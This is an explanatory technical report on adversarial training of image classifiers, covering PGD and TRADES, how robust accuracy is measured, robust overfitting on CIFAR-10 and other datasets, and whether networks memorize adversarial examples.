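# Robust overfitting and the slow rise of robust accuracy in adversarially trained image classifiers

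## What are adversarial training and robust accuracy?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a class such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that many kinds of network fail on such inputs, often with high confidence, and that the same altered image often fools several networks. Adversarial training is the usual remedy. At every training step, an algorithm alters the training images to fool the network, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that this is still widely considered the most effective practical defence.

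Adversarial training works only in part. On CIFAR-10, a small and widely used collection of photographs, the best ordinary classifiers get almost 100% of new images right. The best adversarially trained network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gets 74% right under attack. This gap matters beyond photographs because adversarial training is an unusually clean case of a common way to fix a faulty system, which is to search for failures, correct the ones found, and search again. This report calls that method patching. Its goal is coverage, meaning correct behaviour on all inputs an attacker could produce, whether or not anyone has found them.

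### Why tiny changes work

Even a classifier that only computes a weighted sum can have adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier takes the 3,072 values of a small colour image (32 × 32 pixels in red, green and blue, with each value scaled between 0 and 1), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. It labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01.

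An attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise the score by adding 8/255 wherever the weight is positive and subtracting 8/255 wherever it is negative. This is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, a change people hardly notice. Each change adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but all 3,072 together add 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The classifier then labels any dog image that originally scored above −0.96 as a cat.

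Goodfellow and colleagues make this argument in general form. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the score can shift by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed.

Random noise of the same size has very little effect. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the example is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than when each direction is chosen deliberately. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar difference in training. A network for handwritten digits trained with random noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, while training on adversarial examples lowered the error rate for that kind of network from 89.4% to 17.9%.

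The linear account is an intuition and probably not the full explanation. Deep networks are not linear along the directions that attacks take. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more bends in a network's output along an attack direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. But many small changes can still add up in a deep network when they all push the same way.

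### CIFAR-10 and the attacker's budget

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 values. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the split as 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with every class equally represented in both. The dataset is small and simple by the standards of modern image recognition, so experiments on it take little compute, and the poor scores under attack are harder to excuse.

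To test a defence, researchers first fix a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the classifier. In the usual tests, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, but may make only norm-bounded perturbations, which are changes whose size stays under a limit ε. Two measures of size are common.

- The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which it moves any single value. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, as in the cat and dog example.
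- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual budget is 0.5.

An attacker with the ℓ2 budget could change one value by half the brightness range, or change every value by about 2.3 brightness steps. In the linear example, spreading the change evenly is the best choice and shifts the score by about 0.28. Most work concerns the ℓ∞ budget. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks for ℓ∞ and 20 for ℓ2 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers.

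### One round of adversarial training

The standard recipe goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the aim as a single problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside. For a finite set of training images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

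Here x_i is a training image, y_i is its correct class, δ is the change the attacker adds, and f_θ is the network with weights θ. L is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximum is taken over the allowed changes to each image, to find the one that raises the loss most, and training then looks for the weights that minimize the loss on the changed images.

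If training made the inner maximum, the loss under the worst allowed change, small for every training image, no allowed change to those images would fool the network. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. Adversarial training instead approximates it with an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD), so its protection depends on how close PGD's attacks come to the worst case.

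In one round, with the settings now common, the computer draws a batch of training images, typically 128, and adds a random change within the budget to each. It then runs each image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether the loss would rise or fall if a given pixel value increased slightly. It moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. If that takes a value more than 8/255 from its original, the computer sets it back to that limit, which is the "projection" in the method's name. The computer repeats this step ten times.

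Suppose one value in an image is 100 on the 0–255 scale and the random start makes it 103. If raising it keeps increasing the loss, the attack moves it to 105, 107 and then 109, which is over the limit, so projection returns it to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Ten steps of two add up to 20, and the allowed range is only 16 wide, so the attack can cross from one edge to the other and correct a bad start.

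The network learns only at this point, when the computer adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the 128 attacked images, using their original labels. The computer then discards the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, because of all the gradient computations, a round takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to explain why training on one attacked version of an image should help against the countless others within the budget. This result in optimization states that, for a smooth function, the gradient at the worst point also gives a direction that improves the worst case. Neural networks don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximately worst point, so the case for the method is mostly experimental. When the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points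 around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that some isolated, much worse point could still exist.

Adversarial training keeps generating new attacks because each weight update changes the network, so an earlier attack may no longer be the most damaging one. Each time an image comes up again, PGD starts from a new random point and attacks the current network. An epoch is one pass through all the training images. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and learning-rate decay means cutting it at planned points, so that training makes coarse progress first and fine adjustments later. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used a typical schedule of 200 epochs,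 with a learning rate of 0.1 that they divided by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Such a run generates 10 million attacked images and makes about 78,000 weight updates.

### TRADES

The second widely used recipe, TRADES, is based on a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, illustrate it with a line divided into segments, each as long as the attacker's budget, where the correct class alternates from one segment to the next. A classifier that matches this pattern exactly makes no errors on unmodified points but fails on 100% of them under attack, because an attacker can push every point across a boundary. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

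Their analysis splits the errors under attack into two parts. Some images the network gets wrong anyway. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an allowed change carries them over. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss. In the form that *SORA* (2026) writes out for many classes, it is:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\big\|\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

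The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and equals zero when they agree. The number β sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy and is commonly 6.

In the method of Mądry and colleagues, the attack alters an image to make the network misclassify it, and the network then trains on the attacked image with its correct label. In TRADES, the attack alters the image to change the network's answer, and the correct label is used only with the clean image. The second term of the TRADES loss therefore pushes the network to give the same answer on both images even when its answer on the clean one is wrong, which *Robust Alignment* counts as a problem. Zhang and colleagues also start PGD from a slight random perturbation of the clean image, because the divergence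 and its gradient are both zero at the clean image itself and PGD would never move from there.

Raising the parameter β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with β at 0.1, it classified 91.3% of clean test images correctly but only 26.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. At β = 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at β = 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%.

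### How to read a robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack has altered them within a specified budget, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy is meaningful only when reported with the attack and the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, using a budget of 8/255 throughout. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. The attacker's knowledge also matters. When they computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of the network and applied it to the original, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy trained only on clean images, it was 86.0%, so that test alone would make the network look almost perfectly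 robust.

A weak attack can rank networks in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues tested two large TRADES networks against several attacks, including two earlier ones, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Attack (ℓ∞ budget 0.031) | Network with β = 1 | Network with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.6% | 84.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| DeepFool | 59.1% | 61.4% |
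| PGD, 20 steps | 49.1% | 56.6% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.9% | 56.4% |

On the Carlini–Wagner row the first network looks like the more robust one. Under PGD it is more than seven points worse.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the share of images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change, because another attack may succeed where this one failed. The field therefore settled on a common test, AutoAttack, which is a fixed and fairly strong set of four attacks. Studies that use 40-step PGD instead to save computing time tend to report scores about one percentage point higher, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

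Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack budget. At a budget of zero, it equals clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every value by more than half the range can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the AutoAttack accuracy of standard ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 ranges from 47.0% down to 11.5% across four budgets.

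These scores are all measured on test images, but one can run the same attack on the training images. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, with the same attack and budget for both. Adversarial training directly improves robust accuracy on the training images. It improves robust accuracy on the test images only to the extent that the robustness a network learns from its 50,000 training images generalizes to new ones.

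## What happens to robust accuracy when adversarial training runs to the end?

Rice and colleagues found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through the run and then falls, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They named this robust overfitting. Long training seldom makes an ordinary image classifier worse. The network can reach zero error on its training images, in effect memorizing them, while its accuracy on new images keeps improving or levels off, so people usually train for as long as they can.

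Their main example repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, with ten-step PGD, a budget of 8/255 and the 200-epoch schedule described above. The network is a Wide ResNet, a common design for image recognition with many channels in each layer. Robust accuracy on the test images peaks at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then falls to 48.6% by the end of training. The network therefore gets worse over most of the second half of the run, and the loss of 8.2 points is about 820 of the 10,000 test images.

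While robust accuracy falls, clean accuracy rises slightly, from 86.1% at the robust peak to 86.6% at the end of training. Someone who tracked only clean test accuracy and the scores on the training images would therefore miss the drop in robust accuracy.

Rice, Wong and Kolter's code repository, *robust overfitting* (2020), includes training logs that show, epoch by epoch, how robust accuracy stops rising and starts to fall. In one run, a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18, trains for 110 epochs, with a single learning-rate cut from 0.1 to 0.01 after epoch 60.

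| Epochs completed | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Clean accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (just before the cut) | 46.0% | 47.2% | 73.4% |
| 61 | 52.3% | 51.7% | 79.8% |
| 65 (peak) | 56.3% | 52.6% | 81.1% |
| 110 (end) | 63.9% | 48.1% | 83.3% |

The first epoch after the learning rate cut brings most of the improvement. Over the next 49 epochs, robust accuracy rises by almost 12 points on the training images but loses nearly all of the gain from the cut on the test images. The robust generalization gap grows from about zero to 15.8 points. Measured by average loss on attacked test images, the final network is worse than it was before the cut (1.50 versus 1.41).

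Robust overfitting appears under the same attack the network trained against, and only on images outside the training set. Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure, in which a network trained against a single-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Running PGD on the training images is enough to detect it. Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting in single-step training without catastrophic overfitting, where robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

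### Other datasets and the ℓ2 norm

Rice and colleagues ran the same comparison on three more datasets. SVHN has photographs of house-number digits, CIFAR-100 has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table, "best" is the highest robust test accuracy at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

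| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best | Final | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
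| ImageNet | ℓ2, budget unclear | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

Robust accuracy drops in all eight rows. The "best" column is slightly inflated because it takes the highest of many slightly noisy scores. This inflation matters for the 1.2-point drop on SVHN but is too small to explain a drop of eight points.

The ImageNet drops are the largest and the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues took robust networks that another group had released and continued training them at a low learning rate. For the ℓ∞ network, this raised robust accuracy from 33.6% to 37.3% before the decline began. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs of the ℓ∞ run.

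On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell along with robust accuracy, by 13.5 points in the ℓ∞ run and 23.1 in the ℓ2 run. Those networks were getting worse at recognizing images in general, so they are weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 networks for a decline specific to robustness. The ℓ2 budget is also uncertain, because Rice and colleagues give it as 76/255 in their results table, 128/255 in the main text and 3 in the training details. The correct value is probably 3, about ten times the figure in the table, since it appears in the name of the folder with the logged data.

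### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

The simplest remedy is early stopping: keeping a saved copy of the network, called a checkpoint, from around its peak robust accuracy and discarding later ones. The technique is old, but deep learning researchers had mostly not used it because an ordinary network's best checkpoint tends to come near the end of training.

The point at which training stopped greatly affected comparisons between defences. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES under 20-step PGD, against 45.8% for the original network of Mądry and colleagues. The gain of almost 11 points appeared to come from a better loss function. But the public TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops after epoch 76, almost exactly where robust accuracy peaks. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end of a 200-epoch schedule, its robust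 accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

They then selected the best checkpoint from plain PGD training as well. With the same network design and 20-step attack as in the TRADES evaluation, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, about one percentage point above the published TRADES score. Under their own, slightly stronger attack, PGD reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. So TRADES had appeared better because an early TRADES checkpoint was compared with a late PGD checkpoint.

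Rice and colleagues extend this conclusion to nearly all the algorithmic improvements over PGD training claimed since 2017. They retrained only TRADES in full and relied on published scores for the other methods, but later evidence supports their claim. According to the repository, an AutoAttack evaluation in April 2020 ranked their early-stopped PGD network fifth among all CIFAR-10 defences and first among those without additional training data. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that most proposed improvements help less than early stopping. It also reports that training settings were highly inconsistent across dozens of methods, and that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. An improvement of a few points is therefore weak evidence for a new method unless the method it is compared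 with used the same settings and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint.

These "best" scores all use the test images to choose the checkpoint, so the test is no longer a fair sample of new images. To check how much this matters, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the 1,000. It scored 53.1% on the test images, while the best checkpoint chosen on the test images scored 53.3%. The 0.2-point difference is smaller than the sampling error of a 10,000-image test, which is about half a point. A small validation set is therefore enough to find the peak, and the peak is not an artefact of using the test images to choose the checkpoint.

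Early stopping avoids the decline in robust accuracy but does not raise its peak. Rice and colleagues use their remaining experiments to test whether changing the training could let the network keep improving past that peak.

### Learning-rate schedules

Because the decline on CIFAR-10 sets in after a sudden cut in the learning rate, a gentler schedule might seem likely to prevent it. Rice and colleagues tried four alternatives on the ResNet-18:

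- lowering the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs
- lowering it along a straight line from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- lowering it along a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs
- a cyclic schedule, which raises the rate from zero to 0.2 and brings it back down to zero.

The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred, and all of them peaked lower than the abrupt cut. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding the problem, since its best checkpoint came near the end of the run. Overfitting still eventually stopped the improvement, and stretching the cycle to 300 epochs lowered both the best and the final score. In single-step training, a 50-epoch cycle finished at 46.8%, about as high as the peak of the 200-epoch run. But the number of epochs had to be chosen carefully to avoid undertraining or overfitting the network, which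 in practice amounts to building early stopping into the schedule.

The best robust accuracy stayed between 52.6% and 53.3% whether the learning rate was cut at epoch 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100. Using a learning rate of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the cut raised it to 54.0%, the largest gain from any of this tuning, but the network still overfitted afterwards.

Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting can begin once the learning rate is below some threshold, so the cut itself may not matter. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust accuracy began to fall before any cut, after only nine epochs in the ℓ2 run. A threshold also fits the CIFAR-10 runs, in which the first cut lowers the rate to the same 0.01.

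### Wider networks and double descent

As a modern network grows, its test error often falls, then rises around the size at which the network can just fit the training data, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, differs from the prediction of classical statistics that a larger network will overfit more because it can fit its training data more closely. Researchers often cite double descent to explain why very large networks generalize well under ordinary training.

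Longer training, like a larger network, allows a closer fit to the data, so double descent seems to imply that training longer should eventually help. To separate the effects of training length and network size, Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with width factors from 1 to 20. The width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer, so doubling it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

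| Width factor | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 |

Double descent appeared in the networks at the end of training. Their robust test accuracy kept improving as the width factor increased beyond 5, although networks of that width were still far from fitting all of their attacked training images. The best checkpoints also improved with width, but every network lost robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and the end of training.

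Width and training time therefore have opposite effects on robust test accuracy, although both improve the fit to the training images. A close fit can't be harmful in itself, because the wider networks fit more closely and do better. Widening the network doesn't remove the decline that comes with longer training, at least up to width 20, the largest that the researchers' hardware could run. The width-20 network still ended seven points below its own peak and lower than the peak of the width-10 network.

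### Weight penalties, altered images and extra images

Rice and colleagues tested five standard methods for reducing overfitting on the ResNet-18, tuned each one, and compared them with early stopping.

Two of the methods add a penalty to the loss for large weights. The ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights towards zero. The ℓ2 penalty, better known as weight decay, is proportional to the sum of their squares. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier labels. Each training batch is then half CIFAR-10 images and half extra images.

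| Method | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, 1,000 held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 4.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% | 8.8 or 5.0 |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 2.8 |
| Semi-supervised | 59.8% | 52.9% | 6.9 |

For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint selected using the held-out images. The ℓ2 row has two values because Rice and colleagues report its final accuracy inconsistently. Their main table gives 44.8% (as an error of 55.2%) and repeats 55.2 as the difference, an obvious misprint for 8.8. Their appendix gives 48.6% but still lists a difference of 8.8, which fits only 44.8%. However, they also call the ℓ2 penalty the better of the two weight penalties, which is true only if 48.6% is right. With either value, the ℓ2 penalty does worse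 than early stopping.

No weight penalty setting preserved the peak in robust accuracy and also prevented the later decline. Weak penalties left the overfitting in place, while strong ones made the training and test curves coincide only because the network did badly on both.

Cutout showed the same conflict in a milder form. With its best setting, a square of 14 × 14 pixels, robust accuracy still fell steadily after the peak. Mixup came closer to stopping the decline, and its robust accuracy was noisy but kept improving. Mixup still finished more than two points below early stopping in robust accuracy, with clean accuracy of 76.7% against 81.8% for the early-stopped network. Adding early stopping to either method gave about the same robust accuracy as early stopping alone.

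Of the five remedies, only the extra images clearly raised peak robust accuracy, by about 6.5 points, and only they changed how much robustness the network could carry over to new images. Unlike the other drops, the 6.9-point drop in the row for extra images is mostly the difference between an unusually good epoch and an average one. Robust test accuracy swung over a range of almost ten points from epoch to epoch, even after the training scores had settled, but the smoothed curve stayed roughly flat. These swings are far larger than the test's sampling error, so some checkpoints really are better than others, and choosing one on held-out images still helps.

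### Robust overfitting in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds the effect with standard methods. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares training on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. The decline is more severe at the larger budgets and fairly mild at 2/255. This fits the contrast between adversarial and ordinary training, because ordinary training is adversarial training with a budget of zero.

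Switching to Muon, a newer optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), doesn't remove the problem either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests it on a ResNet-18 and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands attacks under several norms. Muon reached about 40–44% on this measure within 10 to 15 epochs, while the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, was still at 25–35%. But several Muon runs overfitted later, and their last checkpoints scored well below their best ones. The paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on validation images, much as Rice and colleagues did six years earlier. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) already makes this a routine part of training, attacking a validation set at every epoch and using the results to decide when to stop.

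*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same weakness in a broader comparison of 229 networks across seven datasets. Adversarial training gave the best protection against worst-case attacks, but it had a larger gap between training and test performance than methods that train on random perturbations. However, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that BETA, a method in which the attack and the training optimize different objectives, avoids robust overfitting.

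*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images on which ResNet-18 networks, trained with either PGD or TRADES, lose robustness. These are the images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under 20-step PGD but the last checkpoint did not. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of them correctly. Its accuracy on them fell as the perturbation budget grew, while its accuracy on the images that had remained robust stayed stable.

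## Do networks memorize the adversarial examples they are trained on?

Robust overfitting suggests that what a network learns late in adversarial training applies only to its training images. The obvious possible explanation is that the network memorizes these images, meaning that it fits them in a way that carries no information about new ones.

A network can reach a high training score either by memorizing its training images or by learning what cats look like in general. The random-label test distinguishes between these. Researchers replace every training label with a class drawn at random, so one cat may be labeled "truck" and the next "frog". The labels then have no connection to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorizing each image's label. Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors ran this test on ordinary training in 2017 and found that networks fit random labels easily. In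 *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) repeated it with adversarial training, which is harder because the network must also give the random label to every allowed alteration of the image.

### Random labels under attack

Dong and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 using the usual ten-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With the true labels, both PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. With random labels, TRADES still reached almost 100%, but PGD training failed to converge.

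The table gives the TRADES results with and without weight decay and data augmentation (here, random crops and flips of the training images), two standard ways to reduce overfitting.

| Labels | Augmentation and weight decay | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Clean accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 99.7% | 37.5% | 77.5% |
| True | Yes | 97.3% | 49.2% | 84.3% |
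| Random | No | 99.6% | 0.15% | 9.8% |
| Random | Yes | 69.6% | 0.24% | 9.7% |

The third row shows that a network can be almost perfectly robust on 50,000 images and have learned nothing about any others. Its clean test accuracy is no better than guessing, and its robust test accuracy is far below the 10% that a network would score under attack by always giving the same answer. The network got about 979 of the 10,000 test images right by luck, and the attack changed its answer on all but 15 of them.

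The contrast between adversarial training and TRADES also appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other network designs, and under an ℓ2 budget. TRADES could still memorize random labels at 16/255, twice the usual budget. At 32/255 neither method came close to 100% training accuracy on random labels, but adversarial training didn't completely fit the true labels at that budget either.

### What the network memorizes

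In a 200-epoch run, the network trains on only 200 attacked copies of each image. Memorizing those copies would give it little protection, because each new attack produces a different copy. To score near 100% against new attacks, the network has to predict the same label throughout the region the attacker can reach, called the ℓ∞ ball, which is shaped like a cube. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 brightness levels, so the ball contains around 10^3,780 digital images.

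Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, write this kind of memorization as a formula. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it amounts to:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of a training image } x_i \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here f_clean is an ordinary classifier that is accurate on unmodified images but easy to fool. The combined classifier has perfect robust accuracy on its training images, but on new images it has good clean accuracy and poor robust accuracy. An overfitted adversarially trained network behaves in roughly the same way. The formula is an idealization, because real networks carry some robustness over to new images, and the balls around their training images may contain misclassified points that PGD misses.

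The construction works only if balls with different labels don't overlap, so images with different labels must lie more than twice the budget apart. With random labels, almost every pair of images must meet this requirement. The near-perfect TRADES score suggests that CIFAR-10 images are far enough apart for a budget of 8/255.

### Why PGD training fails on random labels

Dong and colleagues first checked the obvious explanations for why PGD training failed to fit the random labels. Larger networks didn't help, and neither did a single-step attack, other optimizers or other learning rates. PGD training converged with a perturbation budget of 1/255 but failed at 2/255.

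They trace the failure to unstable gradients. Let L(θ) be the loss on a clean image for weights θ, and J(θ) the highest loss within the budget around that image. Suppose that moving the image by some distance changes the gradient of the loss, taken with respect to the weights, by at most K times that distance. Then for any two settings of the weights:

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

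The proof uses the fact that the worst point lies within ε of the clean image, so its gradient differs from the clean gradient by at most εK. Comparing the gradients at two settings of the weights adds this difference twice, once for each setting.

When the two weight settings are almost the same, their clean gradients are too, so the first term on the right nearly vanishes, but the 2εK term remains. A tiny weight update can change which point in the ball is worst. The gradient may then jump, so one step may partly undo the previous one.

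The inequality is an upper bound, so it permits jumps without showing that they happen. TRADES also has a bound of this form, with a constant that nobody can compare with K, so the theorem alone can't explain why one method converges and the other doesn't, and that part of the argument rests on measurements. When Dong and colleagues moved the weights of an untrained network in a random direction, the PGD gradient changed abruptly even for small steps, while the gradients of TRADES and of the clean loss changed smoothly. During training, the PGD gradients on the same data were also less similar from one epoch to the next.

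TRADES avoids the problem because the clean-image term in its loss dominates at first. For about 25 epochs, clean accuracy on the randomly labelled training images rises while robust accuracy stays flat. The network first memorizes the images, then extends each label to the perturbation ball around its image.

If this explanation is right, adding a clean loss should also help PGD training converge. Dong and colleagues gave the clean loss a weight of 1 − γ and the PGD loss a weight of γ, and gradually raised γ from 0 to 1. Training then converged on the random labels. The loss at the end was the PGD loss alone, so a solution that memorizes the labels exists under that loss, and plain PGD training had failed to reach it.

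### Partly wrong labels, regularizers and complexity measures

Random labels are an extreme case, so Dong and colleagues also replaced only some of the labels. The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily as they replaced more, until PGD training stopped converging at 80%. In these runs, test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the wrong labels. Networks apparently first learn the patterns that many images share, then memorize the exceptions. Robust overfitting follows the same course even without corrupted labels, so Dong and colleagues suspected that something in the original dataset acts like wrong labels.

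They conclude that regularizers, the standard tools against overfitting, don't significantly affect a network's ability to memorize adversarial examples. Their results support the weaker claim that a regularized network can still memorize most of them. Augmentation and weight decay together cut robust training accuracy on random labels from 99.6% to 69.6%, which is a large reduction, but the network still fits about 70% of random labels under attack. The true-label rows of the table also show that a network without these regularizers reaches 37.5% robust test accuracy, so regularizers can't be the main reason that robustness generalizes at all.

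Another common idea is that simpler networks generalize better, so that a measure of complexity should predict the robust generalization gap. Dong and colleagues compared four such measures on networks trained with true and random labels:

- the spectral norm, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input
- the ℓ1 norm of the weights
- the curvature of the loss around the input images
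- the flatness of the loss when the weights move in a random direction.

Both norms and the curvature failed to predict generalization reliably. By these measures, some networks trained on random labels, with generalization gaps of up to 99 points, were less complex than networks trained on true labels. Flatness was more reliable, but Dong and colleagues still consider robust generalization unexplained.

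### Which real images networks memorize

The random-label test shows what networks can do, not what they do with real labels. A more direct test is to leave an image out of training and see whether the network still gets it right. The usual memorization score for a training image x_i with label y_i is:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i) = \Pr[F(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training with } x_i] - \Pr[F(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training without } x_i]$$

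If networks classify an image correctly 95% of the time when they have trained on it and 20% when they haven't, the image's score is 0.75.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran a group version of this test on CIFAR-10. They ranked the training images by how often networks got them wrong during training, then trained one network on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. Robust accuracy on those 5,000 images was as high as 100% in the first network and 0% in the second. By contrast, a network that had never trained on the 5,000 easiest images still classified many of them correctly under attack.

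The zero is partly due to the selection, since the hardest images are by definition the ones networks tend to get wrong. Leaving out 5,000 images together also removes any similar images that might have helped. But the network reaches 100% robust accuracy on these images when it trains on them, even though it learned nothing useful about them from the other 45,000.

Those images also contribute very little to robustness on other images. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust test accuracy hardly changed, but doing the same to the 5,000 easiest images lowered it throughout training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images, a fifth of the training set, raised robust test accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing more than about a fifth made robustness worse again.

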